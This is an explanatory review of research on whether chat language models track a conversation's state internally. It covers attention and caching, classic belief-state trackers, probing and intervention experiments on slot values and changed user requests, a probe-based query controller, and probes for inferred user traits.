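# Can language models represent where a dialogue is going?

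## How a chatbot carries a conversation from one turn to the next

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A chatbot consists of such a network and the software that passes conversations to it. The design has no dedicated place for storing what a conversation is about, what the user wants or how the exchange will end. Yet chatbots often stay on topic through long conversations and usually cope when a user changes their mind. Researchers have therefore looked for an implicit record of the dialogue's course in the numbers the network computes between receiving a message and answering it.

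### From message to reply

When a user sends a message, the software first turns the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, describes the procedure. Each message gets a marker that identifies its role as user, assistant, or system (standing instructions, usually at the start). The markers differ between models, even between two fine-tuned from the same base. At the end, the software adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. In either case, the network is continuing a single text that includes both the user's messages and the assistant's.

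The software has to supply the conversation so far again for every reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with each request and may write the earlier assistant messages by hand. OpenAI likewise calls each generation request "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation itself on their own servers. OpenAI's version stores items such as messages, tool calls and tool outputs, with no separate entry for what the user is trying to do.

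Inside the network, every token starts as a vector of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector at one token position and one layer is a hidden state. At each layer the network computes three more vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position *t*, it compares the query at *t* with the keys at positions 1 to *t*, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

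$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad \alpha_{ts}\propto\exp\!\left(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key vector. This operation is called attention, and in a standard model it is the only way information moves between positions. The sum stops at *t* because the causal mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones. If a user writes "Friday" and, forty tokens later, "Saturday", the hidden states at "Saturday" can draw on "Friday", but not the reverse.

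The network converts the final hidden state at the last position of the text into one score for each token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a marker that ends the reply. This process is called autoregressive generation. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) divides it into a prefilling phase, in which the network processes the whole input in a single pass, and a decoding phase, in which it adds one token at a time.

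Because of the causal mask, later tokens never change the representation of a token the network has already processed, as Hugging Face's *Caching* explains. The software can therefore store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache and compute only the new ones. In *SwiftCache*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of caching on a collection of real multi-turn conversations. The software could reuse stored results for 90.7% of the input, and the wait for the first token of a reply fell from 0.72 to 0.11 seconds.

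The cache saves time without adding information. Given the same tokens, the same model would compute the same keys and values again, apart from rounding differences. If a company deleted the cache between turns, the chatbot would reply more slowly but lose no information about the conversation. More generally, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model has no actual memory and uses the text itself as a scratch pad. The paper uses "mental state" only for the activations that the model computes from that text.

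A chatbot can carry information forward by writing it down. If the assistant's reply restates the booking so far, the restatement stays in the transcript and every later reply can draw on it. Reasoning models produce many such notes because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI documents a setting that lets some of its models carry earlier reasoning into later turns. It is harder to determine whether a model's hidden states contain a usable record when none has been written as text.

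### The older design, and a booking that changes

Earlier dialogue systems, the kind that answered telephone enquiries about buses and restaurants, had an explicit record. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, review the most developed version. At each turn (one user message together with the system's reply) one component interprets the user's words. A second component updates a belief state, which in this design is a probability distribution over the possible states of the dialogue. A third, the policy, chooses the next action from the belief state. The update follows from Bayes' rule:

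$$b_{t+1}(s')=\eta\,P(o_{t+1}\mid s',a_t)\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

For every candidate state *s′*, the system estimates how likely the dialogue was to move there from each earlier state *s* after the system's last action *a*, and how well *s′* explains the input it just received, *o*. The constant η rescales the results so that they add up to one. The transition term includes the probability that the user's goal has changed. Even a moderately sized system could have more than ten billion states, so engineers had to approximate the calculation.

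Changes of goal were common enough to need the attention. Henderson, Thomson and Williams (2014), in *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, describe a competition on restaurant search in which callers changed at least one requirement in about 40% of dialogues. Each attribute that a caller could specify, such as food or area, was a slot, and each slot held a value, a mark for "no preference" or a mark for "not yet given". One of the simple trackers that the organisers supplied as a baseline keeps a fraction *q* of its old belief in a value and adds the new evidence *e* for it:

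$$P_t(v)=q_t\,P_{t-1}(v)+e_t(v)$$

For the probabilities to sum to 1, *q* must equal 1 minus the total evidence about that slot in the current turn.

In a three-turn booking, a user asks for a table for two on Friday, then adds that the food should be Italian, then changes the day to Saturday. Suppose the interpreting component assigns 0.8 to "Friday" in the first message and 0.9 to "Saturday" in the third. The second message contains no evidence about the day, so *q* is 1 and the belief in Friday stays at 0.8. In the third turn, *q* drops to 0.1, which reduces the belief in Friday from 0.8 to 0.08.

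| After turn | Explicit belief state | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day: Friday 0.80, not given 0.20. People: two. | The text of turn 1, with keys and values for each token at every layer |
| 2 | Day: as before. People: two. Food: Italian. | The same keys and values, unaltered, and new ones for turn 2 |
| 3 | Day: Saturday 0.90, Friday 0.08, not given 0.02. People: two. Food: Italian. | All earlier keys and values, unaltered even at "Friday", and new ones for turn 3, including those at "Saturday" |

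Many later trackers do without the probabilities. In *State Value Generation with Prompt Learning and Self-Training* (2024), a newly filled slot is added to the list, and a changed value replaces the old one, so Friday would be deleted.

The language model has no entry for the day and no operation that overwrites one, but it could still work out the current day. Dokme and Heck (2026) point out in *Lost with a Map* that the causal mask protects the old value only at the place where the user mentioned it. The architecture allows the network to assemble an up-to-date summary at the position where it begins its reply. Whether it does so is an empirical question, and their experiments found that both the old and new values were still readable after a change.

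The second difference, perhaps the more important one, is the causal link from state to action. In the keynote *The Conversation Inside the Model*, Heck (2026), an engineer who worked on several commercial voice assistants, counts this link among the things that disappeared with the move to chat models. In the older design, an engineer who saw "Saturday 0.90" in the belief state knew that the next action would depend on it, because the policy had no other input. Someone who finds "Saturday" in a language model's hidden states can't assume that the model's next response will depend on it.

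### Four questions about the course of a dialogue

"Where a dialogue is going" can mean four things. The first is what the user currently wants, such as a table on Saturday. The second is who the user is and their underlying goal. They might be a nervous host, a regular, or someone planning a marriage proposal without mentioning it. The third is what the model is about to say, such as a restaurant's name six tokens ahead or the structure of the whole reply. The fourth is what the user will do next, such as accept, complain or leave.

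These questions call for different evidence. The current request is in the transcript, though its parts may contradict each other, while the user's character and purposes mostly have to be inferred from hints. The network's own computation will produce the model's next words. The user's next message depends on a person outside the network, so even a perfect model could only assign probabilities to it. Success on one question is weak evidence about the others. For questions about the future, the horizon also matters, meaning how many tokens, events or turns ahead the prediction reaches.

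The builders of explicit systems had already tried to look ahead. Young and colleagues' full update rule includes a model of the user, which is the probability that a person with a certain goal would say a certain thing after the system's last words. Henderson and colleagues labelled their dialogues a second time, marking each turn with the value the caller would later settle on, to test whether a tracker could predict an intention before the caller stated it.

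### Reading information and showing that the model uses it

Researchers usually read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier or regression. In the standard setup, described in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues, 2020), researchers freeze the dialogue model, run it over labelled texts, save its hidden states, and train only the classifier on them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and compares it with a threshold. For the booking, a researcher might collect the hidden states just before the third reply in each of a thousand dialogues, train a probe to tell Friday bookings from Saturday ones, and test it on new dialogues. High accuracy means that the day can be read from the hidden state at that point.

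Information that a probe finds in a model's hidden states may also be readable in the text. The model computes those states from the transcript, so a probe that identifies beginners may only be detecting the word "beginner". A text-only baseline checks for this by making the same prediction from the text without the hidden states. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) builds its baseline from the same kind of classifier as its probe, with word counts in place of the model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both a classifier trained on the prompt and a constant guess of the most common answer. The comparison matters in practice, because *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that wording alone predicts traits such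 as a user's age and gender almost as well as some well-known probes do.

This standard is still relative to the baseline. The text and the model's weights determine the hidden states, so an ideal reader who had both could work out anything a probe finds. If a probe beats a word-count classifier, the network has made explicit something that word counts miss, but a stronger baseline might do as well as the probe.

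A probe that meets this standard can still be reading information the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an extreme toy case in which a model always outputs the first of its options, although its score for the second reveals the right answer exactly. In the restaurant example, the score for "Saturday" would be higher when Saturday was correct, but never high enough for the chatbot to choose it. A probe on the scores would identify the right day every time, even when the chatbot booked the wrong one.

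Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the input or the model's internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes. These interventions include erasing part of a hidden state, copying in a hidden state from another conversation, and blocking attention to a particular word. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model writes.

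Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used erasure to test a probe for truth. They asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge whether factual statements were true or false, but instructed it to answer wrongly. They split its hidden states into 16,384 components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few parts. Then they ranked the components by their weight in the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 components were in the top hundred of both lists. Erasing components that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they erased. Erasing components that ranked high only by probe weight flipped 6%, and erasing random ones flipped 1%. But erasing the probe-only components shifted the probe's output almost five times as far as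 erasing the shared ones did.

The contrast was weaker in their repeat runs on resampled data, where the three rates were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, but the order was the same every time. The result also comes from a single probe on a true-or-false task, which is quite different from an open conversation.

A model can also use information that probes mostly fail to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. When the researchers swapped certain internal vectors, the model's count changed, even though probes recovered little about the count from those vectors. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

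When a probe can predict a later event from a model's hidden state, that state may reflect anticipation of the event or, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) observes, only information useful for the current word. For example, a user's irritation shapes the reply the model is writing now and also makes a complaint two turns later more likely, so a probe could predict the complaint by detecting only the irritation.

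Some researchers describe conversation models using terms from control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines. A system is observable if an engineer can infer its internal state from its outputs, and controllable if suitable inputs can drive it to a desired state. Heck applies both ideas to conversation models by asking "can we read the state?" and "can we write it?"

Whether a model's internal state can be worked out from the conversation depends on what the observer can see. Liu and colleagues prove that a language model is observable when its whole context is visible, because the text then determines the internal computation. If the provider has added a system prompt that the user cannot see, the same visible text can come from several different sequences of internal states. A researcher with a copy of the weights can inspect every hidden state but still has to interpret it, which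 researchers try to do with probes.

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) was an early attempt to determine which outputs a prompt can make a model produce. Steering experiments study which outputs can be produced by changing the model's hidden states instead, but a large enough change will alter almost any model's output. For example, adding a vector might change a model's bookings from Friday to Saturday. This doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to choose the day. To test that, researchers would also have to remove the direction and see whether the model starts getting the day wrong.

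## Keeping track of a booking without an explicit record

In 2020, two groups used probes to look for the contents of a belief state inside neural networks, and each found only part of it. Saleh and colleagues tested small chat models on eight tasks, including identifying what the user of a booking service intended. In most cases, their probes did worse on the models' hidden states than on a plain average of the models' input word vectors. Shuffling the messages in the training conversations changed the average score by at most two percentage points, so the models had apparently learned little from their order.

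*Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models* (Wu and Xiong, 2020) examined twelve pretrained models. For most of them, a probe could identify what a system message was doing, such as recommending a place or confirming a booking, with an F1 score above 0.75. (F1 combines the share of the probe's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) For the slots, or specific details, in a message, the score stayed below 0.30. This suggests that the models represented the kind of exchange but few of its details.

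Neither group tested whether the models used the information that the probes detected. Dokme and Heck tested this in 2026 on eight chat models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, by tracing the information from the user's words to the action the model took.

### What a probe can read before the model acts

The eight models are a smaller and a larger version from each of four open families: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2. The dialogues come from MultiWOZ and SGD, two large collections of conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. Every turn is labeled with the user's current request. The model's action is a one-line database query, such as a restaurant search with the food and area slots filled in.

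Dokme and Heck trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last position before this query, taken from a layer about 70% of the way up the network. On held-out MultiWOZ dialogues, the probes identified the active domain (the kind of service under discussion) with an F1 score of 0.926 to 0.976, depending on the model. For the slots that the user had constrained, the score was 0.752 to 0.808, far above that of Wu and Xiong's probes on a related task. When the researchers compressed the hidden state to 32 numbers chosen to preserve the slot information, the slot score fell to between 51% and 58% of its full value. The network therefore doesn't seem to keep its list of slots in one small part of the hidden state.

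The values in those slots were much harder to find. The researchers probed each model in two places, using 3,255 cases in which the user had stated a value exactly three turns before the query. The probes identified the value with 96.1% to 99.3% accuracy at the words where the user stated it, but with only 18.2% to 31.3% accuracy at the position just before the query.

The high score at the mention is unsurprising, since the hidden states there come from the words that name the value. The low score before the query is more informative. At that position, the models represented the slots but not their values, at least not in a form that a linear probe could read.

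The values became easier to read one step later. When the researchers wrote the domain and the slot's name into the query, the same kind of probe, placed at the end of that text, identified the value in 61.8% to 94.2% of cases. If a user had asked for a cheap restaurant, a probe placed before the query could probably detect that the user had specified a price range, but a probe could usually identify "cheap" only once the query had reached "pricerange:". At that position the model is about to write the value, so the probe may be picking up little more than the next word. The improvement also depended on the kind of slot. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy reached 82% to 98% for slots with a short list of options, but only 3% to 36% for names, times and booking numbers.

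These scores compare probes at different places inside the network, and none has a text-only baseline. For a later comparison, Dokme and Heck trained a small text model to list slots and their values, and it reached an F1 score of 0.84 on single-domain turns. Those turns were easier, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a small text model could evidently identify the user's request about as well as the probes could.

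### After the user changes their mind

In many SGD dialogues, the user replaces one value with another. The researchers trained probes to choose between the old and new values in 304 such cases, where guessing would score 50%. The probes identified the old value with 86.8% to 89.8% accuracy where the user mentioned it, and the new value with 88.5% to 94.1% accuracy where the user mentioned that one. Both values therefore remain available to the model when it writes its next query.

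The model also needs to represent which value is current, and the probes did little better than guessing at this. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of short dialogues that mention the same two values and differ only in a final cue about which one applies. In half of the test items, the value mentioned last was not the current one, so always choosing the latest mention would fail on those items. A probe applied just before the query picked the current value in 51.0% to 59.1% of items. On the real changes in SGD, it was correct 47.7% to 57.6% of the time.

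The larger models did much better than their probes. A pair counted as correct only if the model favoured the current value in both dialogues, so a model that ignored the final cue would get every pair wrong. Llama-3.1-70B got 72.1% of pairs right and Qwen2.5-7B only 2.7%. On the items where the probe was wrong, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and the two largest models still favoured the current value 76% to 82% of the time. These models could evidently work out which value was current, even though the probe couldn't decode it from the hidden state it was given.

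Dokme and Heck also tried more flexible, nonlinear probes, which did no better. But they ran these on only four small models, which themselves chose the current value in just 43% to 58% of the items, so there may have been nothing for a better probe to find. It would be more interesting to test a nonlinear probe on Llama-3.1-70B, or a probe that reads several positions at once.

### Blocking, swapping and masking a mention

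To test whether a model retrieves a value from the words where the user stated it, the researchers first blocked attention to those words. They chose cases in which the user had stated the value at least three turns earlier and the system had not repeated it, and prevented every later position from attending to the words at any layer. The models selected the right value in 47% to 61% of cases without the block and 20% to 24% with it. Blocking an equally long stretch elsewhere in the conversation changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

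With the block in place, the slot probe gave the same answers as before in more than 98% of cases. Perhaps the rest of the user's sentence revealed which slot the user was filling. Because the block also disturbs anything that later words would have computed from the mention, it can't show whether the model looks the value up directly or passes it along through the words in between.

The other two interventions need a finer measure than right or wrong. For a dialogue history *H* and two competing values, the researchers compared log-probabilities:

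$$z(H)=\log P(v_1\mid H)-\log P(v_2\mid H)$$

Here $v_1$ is the value in the mention under study, $v_2$ is its rival, and the logarithm is natural. A *z* of zero means the model assigns the two values equal probability, and each additional unit multiplies the odds of $v_1$ over $v_2$ by about 2.7.

Suppose a model assigns "cheap" a probability of 0.80 and "expensive" 0.02. The ratio is 40 to 1, so *z* is log 40, or 3.7. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.60, the ratio becomes 1 to 60 and *z* becomes −4.1. *z* has fallen by 7.8, so the odds of "cheap" over "expensive" have fallen by a factor of 2,400.

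In the swapping experiment, the researchers ran the model on a second dialogue that differed only in the stated value. They copied the hidden states at that value from an early layer and pasted them over those at the original value. The transcript still contained the original word, but the preference reversed in all eight models, with average shifts of 6.55 to 14.22 units. In Qwen2.5-7B, *z* went from 4.2 in favour of the original value (odds of about 65 to 1) to 4.4 in favour of the substitute (about 80 to 1). The eight models wrote the substitute value in 58–67% of cases, up from 9–12%. Pasting in random numbers, a value for a different slot, or the right value in the wrong place weakened the original preference but did not reverse it. The hidden states where a value is mentioned therefore help determine which value the model writes.

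The third intervention tests whether a mention counts for less once it is out of date. In a typical pair of dialogues, the user asks for a cheap restaurant, names an area, and then says to make it expensive instead. The system replies only that it has made a note. In one version the user then confirms the change, and in the other the user says to ignore it and keep the first price range. The word "cheap" stands in the same position in both, so the researchers could hide exactly the same tokens when the value was current and when it was superseded. For each version they calculated

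$$\Delta = z(H_{\text{masked}})-z(H)$$

Across eight models, with 214 pairs each, hiding the mention changed the log-odds of its value by an average of −14.66 when the value was current and −6.31 when it was superseded. These changes correspond to cutting the odds by factors of about 2.3 million and 550. Hiding a random stretch of the same length had almost no effect. The gap between current and superseded values appeared in every model, ranging from 2.7 units in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to 16.1 in Qwen2.5-72B.

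Some of this gap would appear in any model that usually gets the answer right, because *z* starts high when "cheap" is current and has further to fall. The experiment shows that the user's last message changes how much the first mention matters, but Dokme and Heck do not infer a separate mechanism that marks values as valid or expired. The figure of −6.31 is perhaps more striking, because a language model with a clean record of the booking would have little need for the old value at all.

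They also measured how often hiding the mention turned a correct choice into a wrong one, and found that this happened more when the value was current. This adds less than it seems to, because a model that always favoured "cheap", regardless of the user's final message, would produce the same pattern. If hiding "cheap" lowers the model's support for "cheap", it will damage correct choices when cheap is right and can only help when expensive is right.

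The old mention continued to have an effect as the conversation went on. In the turn where the user changed a value, the new mention had more effect than the old one in all eight models. Four turns later, the two effects were statistically indistinguishable in four models, and the old mention had the greater effect in the other four. Those four models had not necessarily returned to the old value, because the researchers hid only the original mentions, and a model could still get the new value from anywhere it had been repeated.

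### When does the model work out which value applies?

If the network doesn't update a record when the user speaks, it may choose between the competing values only when it needs one. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence of this on a simpler task. They gave Gemma and Llama models short texts in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, and someone then swaps the contents of R and S. The model has to output what box R contains now. A network that updated its representation at the swap would link box R to the sock from then on.

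The researchers ran the models on slightly different versions of the text and copied hidden states from one run to another, to see which positions carried the answer. The information about the sock came directly from where the text first mentioned it. The models used the swap mainly at the end, when they had to answer. Copying the hidden state at that last position had a stronger effect than copying the one at the end of the swap sentence. The models appeared to keep the original pairs and apply the swap while looking up the answer.

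In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Oh and Demberg traced most of this behaviour to 38 of the network's 672 attention heads, the separate attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. With only those heads working normally, the model answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 100% for the intact model and 34% when the researchers kept random heads instead. One group of heads determined which position in the text the model drew its answer from. When the researchers made these heads attend as they would if the answer were in the other position, the score for "rabbit", the object mentioned there, rose greatly.

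This fits the booking results, in which a value became readable only after the query had named its slot. But the box task is much simpler than a booking, because the text contains one explicit swap and the question names the box. A user who says "actually, could we do something a bit nicer?" is asking for a change without naming the slot or its new value.

Dokme and Heck call the pattern in their results append–select–deploy. The model adds new information to the old instead of replacing it (append). It then has to choose which value applies (select) and put it in the query (deploy). In the older systems, which kept explicit belief states, the software handled the last step.

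### When the query leaves something out

To see which step goes wrong in practice, Dokme and Heck had the models search for hotels, restaurants and attractions on behalf of a simulated user. The models often omitted something the user had asked for. For each omission, the researchers used a probe on the hidden state before the query to estimate the probability that the slot was active. They then supplied the slot's name and checked whether the model gave the right value a higher log-probability than any competing value.

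An omission counts as a *structure* failure if the probe gives the slot a probability of 30% or less. If the probability is at least 70%, the omission is a *binding* failure when the model prefers a wrong value, and a *deployment* failure when the right value is available but doesn't appear in the query. The remaining cases are ambiguous.

The researchers then tried a repair they call slot forcing. They kept the model's query, added only the name of the missing slot, and let the model continue. The table gives the number of omissions of each type in Qwen2.5-7B and the share that slot forcing repaired in two models.

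| Type of omission | Cases in Qwen2.5-7B | Repaired in Qwen2.5-7B | Repaired in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 230 | 47.8% | 12.5% |
| Binding | 38 | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Deployment | 197 | 93.4% | 48.6% |
| Ambiguous | 222 | 55.4% | 13.3% |

Naming the slot repaired deployment failures more often than structure failures in all six models that the researchers tested this way. It rarely repaired binding failures, but that result is partly circular, because an omission counts as a binding failure only if the model prefers a wrong value after seeing the slot's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, naming the slot repaired almost half of the structure failures, in which the probe had found the slot inactive, so the model could often retrieve the value even in those cases.

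The mix of failures also varied a lot between models. Deployment failures made up 55% of the omissions in the smaller OLMo model and 11% in the smaller Mistral model, and between a quarter and a half of each model's omissions were ambiguous. The categories are useful for choosing a repair, but they don't explain why the omissions happen.

The models occasionally wrote a query containing a value that the user had already replaced. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 29 of 753 suitable cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 121 of 884. When the researchers hid the outdated mention and had the model write the query again, this repaired 59% of Qwen's errors and 39% of Llama's, while hiding unrelated words repaired 7% to 11%. When the original query was correct, hiding the outdated mention almost never made it wrong, but hiding the current one did so for 90% of Qwen's queries and 84% of Llama's.

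This may be the most convincing result in the paper, because the errors arose naturally and the intervention removed the suspected cause without supplying the answer. The intervention isn't a practical fix, however, because someone has to know which mention is out of date before hiding it.

### Editing the query from outside

Dokme and Heck used these findings to build the State–Action Controller, a small program that checks the model's query before it goes to the database. Before the query, the slots could be read from the model's hidden state but their current values couldn't, so the controller gets the slots from the hidden state and the values from the user's messages.

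Suppose a user wants a cheap hotel in the centre, and the model writes a query that includes the area and a requirement for parking but omits the price range. A linear probe gives each slot a probability. If the price range scores above 0.70, a controller proposes to add it and searches the user's messages for the latest price range they stated. If parking scores below 0.50, the controller deletes it unless the user's messages support it. The controller replaces an existing value only if the user later stated a different one in a message containing a phrase that signals a change. If the edited query isn't valid, the system uses the original.

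The researchers compared the controller with two methods that restore an explicit record. In one, the same language model receives a list of allowed slots and writes out the user's complete current request before each search, with or without examples. In the other, a separate T5 text model, trained on the same 22,083 dialogue turns as the controller's probe, writes out the request. In both, software then turns the record into a query. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 simulated users with each of five models, and the table gives averages over those models.

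| Method | Tasks completed | Exactly correct queries | Correct drafts left correct | Incorrect drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 27.2% | 31.8% | – | – |
| Prompted tracker, no examples | 32.8% | 35.3% | 50.3% | 20.9% |
| Prompted tracker, ten examples | 36.3% | 39.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Trained T5 tracker | 37.2% | 54.9% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| State–Action Controller | 37.1% | 62.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
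| Query built from the true request | 42.3% | 98.3% | – | – |

The controller almost doubled the share of exact queries but raised task success by only ten percentage points. Even with nearly perfect queries (last row), the models completed just 42.3% of tasks, so most of the remaining failures must have other causes, for instance how the model replies to the user once it has the search results.

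The controller and the trained tracker are tied on overall task success, though the controller did better with the larger OLMo model and worse with the smaller one. The controller's clearest advantage is that it spoils fewer correct queries. The T5 tracker, which rewrites the whole request every time, spoiled about nine times as many. The controller's probe is also much smaller, with at most about 51,000 parameters compared with 60.5 million in the tracker. The controller added 5 to 7 milliseconds per search, while the prompted tracker took around a second.

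About two-fifths of the controller's gain could have been achieved without using a probe to read the hidden state. Some of the models' queries contained slots or values that the database doesn't recognise, and deleting those would have raised the share of exact queries from 31.8% to 44.5%.

The probe accounts for much of the rest. In tests on recorded dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, the full controller got 70.8% of queries exactly right, but only 58.6% when given probe outputs from other dialogues in the same domain. A version that chose slots by searching the user's messages for known values scored 50.1%, slightly below the unedited model. This search is a weak text-only baseline because it can't distinguish a slot the user never mentioned from one they mentioned in unfamiliar words. A stronger baseline would use the same editing rules with a small classifier that learns from the text alone which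 slots are active. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that reading the slots from the hidden state is convenient and takes little compute, but not that the hidden state is a better source than the transcript.

The controller also works outside the network, so its success isn't evidence that the model relies on the same slot information. For the omissions it repaired, the probe had found the slot active, but the model's query left it out. The controller repaired 83% of deployment failures but only 13% of binding failures. In more than half of the binding failures, the user's messages contained no usable value.

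### Knowing the request without acting on it

A training experiment on a different task also found that a model can keep the right record without following it. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) used conversations in which users add, change and withdraw formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. It trained Llama-3.1-8B to list the current and withdrawn rules before each answer. On familiar kinds of rule, the list was exactly right in 92% of turns. Yet the model followed withdrawn rules 25.8% of the time, up from 11.0% before training.

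The model had learned to follow rules more reliably, including those it had just listed as withdrawn. A short second round of training mostly fixed this by contrasting answers that obeyed a withdrawn rule with answers that didn't. Obedience to withdrawn rules fell to 4.2%, while the accuracy of the lists hardly changed, so the second round evidently improved how the model used this record.

Varshney and Yadav also asked the untrained model to keep such a list, without giving it examples. Almost none of its lists were right, and it followed current rules 59% of the time, down from 79%. The prompted trackers in the booking experiment helped on average, but there the prompt named the allowed slots and ordinary software turned the list into a query, so the language model never had to act on its own list.

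### Beyond simulated bookings

The booking experiments depend on knowing in advance what a user might ask for. The probes need labelled examples of each slot, the prompt lists the slots by name, and the controller handles only one domain per query. A conversation about a divorce or a software project has no short list of slots like the one for a restaurant search, so it's not obvious what a probe for "the current request" should detect.

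The users in the main comparison were simulated and spoke in fixed templates, so Dokme and Heck also tested the controller on more natural language. When another language model rewrote the simulated users' messages this way, the controller's advantage in task success stayed at ten percentage points. On 4,490 turns from dialogues written by people, the controller raised the share of exact queries from 16.8% to 32.6%, a smaller gain from a lower starting point than in the main comparison. Because these transcripts were fixed, the researchers couldn't measure whether the users would have got what they wanted. About a fifth of the values in the transcripts never appeared in the user's messages, often because the system had suggested a place and the user had accepted it.

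All eight models are open ones from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models might handle changes of mind better, but they still have trouble with them. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found that GPT 5.5's score on maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% when a simulated user revealed, revised and switched requests along the way.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) isolates the effect of a change that the user proposes and then accepts or rejects. For example, a user buying four bags asks about buying two, then decides to stay with four. Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, average accuracy was 55.4% without a proposed change, 49.9% when the user accepted the change and 47.4% when the user rejected it. Of the errors that appeared only after a rejection, 60% contained the rejected content. After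 an accepted change, 31% of the new errors contained the old requirement.

A rejected proposal also lowered accuracy when the whole task fitted into one message, so the problem didn't depend entirely on having several turns. The effect varied by model. On maths, a rejected proposal lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by almost 15 percentage points but didn't lower Claude Sonnet 5's. Chen and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so they can't tell whether a model that used the rejected number had picked the wrong value or had picked the right one and failed to act on it.

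## Does the model form a picture of its user?

A chatbot usually has to infer a user's age, education or reasons for asking from hints before it can adapt to them. Researchers call the result a user model, meaning whatever information a language model's hidden states contain about a user's traits, knowledge or goals.

Much of the interest in user models goes back to a dashboard that Chen, Wu and colleagues built in 2024 for Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. The dashboard showed people estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, based on the chatbot's hidden states, and let them change these estimates. To get labelled conversations, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with known traits.

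Two sets of linear probes identified the four traits from the model's hidden states. The reading probes, applied after an added prompt that asks the model about the user, were 94% to 98% accurate. The control probes, applied at the end of the user's own message, were 91% to 96% accurate. The added prompt may lead the model to infer the user's age when it would not otherwise do so, so the control probes are better evidence about ordinary conversation, even though they scored slightly lower.

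The researchers also used the control probes to steer the model. When they added a probe's direction to the hidden states, the model's answers shifted to suit a user with the chosen trait.

### How much does the wording give away?

A score of 98% sounds like strong evidence that the model knows the user's age. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg compares such scores with two reference points. The floor is how well a simple description of the input, such as counts of its words, already predicts the trait. The ceiling is how well anyone could predict it from the whole input. For a numerical trait *T*, a simple description *O* and the full input *I*, they are

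$$\text{floor}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)},\qquad \text{ceiling}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

The denominator measures how much the trait varies between users, and the numerator measures how much of that variation remains, on average, once the simple description or the full input is known. If knowing the word counts removes 60% of the variation in users' ages, the floor is 0.6. The full input includes everything in the simple description, so the ceiling can't be lower than the floor. The model computes its hidden states from the full input, so in principle no probe can score above the ceiling.

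The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. A probe can only show that the model adds something to the simple description if its score falls within that gap, so Garg measures how much of the gap it covers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

*U* is 0 for a probe that does no better than the simple description and 1 for a probe that recovers everything the input reveals. For categorical traits, *U* uses accuracy instead of the share of variance.

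Suppose a probe identifies first-time visitors to a restaurant in 80 of 100 conversations. If predictions from word counts are right in 70 and the best possible reader is right in 90, *U* is 10/20, or 0.5. If the word-count predictions are instead right in 79, *U* is 1/11, or about 0.09, although the probe's score hasn't changed.

For the dashboard study, Garg trained a classifier on the released conversations using only single words, pairs of words and short strings of characters. The true ceiling was unknown, so the calculation sets it to 1.

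| Trait | Wording alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | *U* of reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
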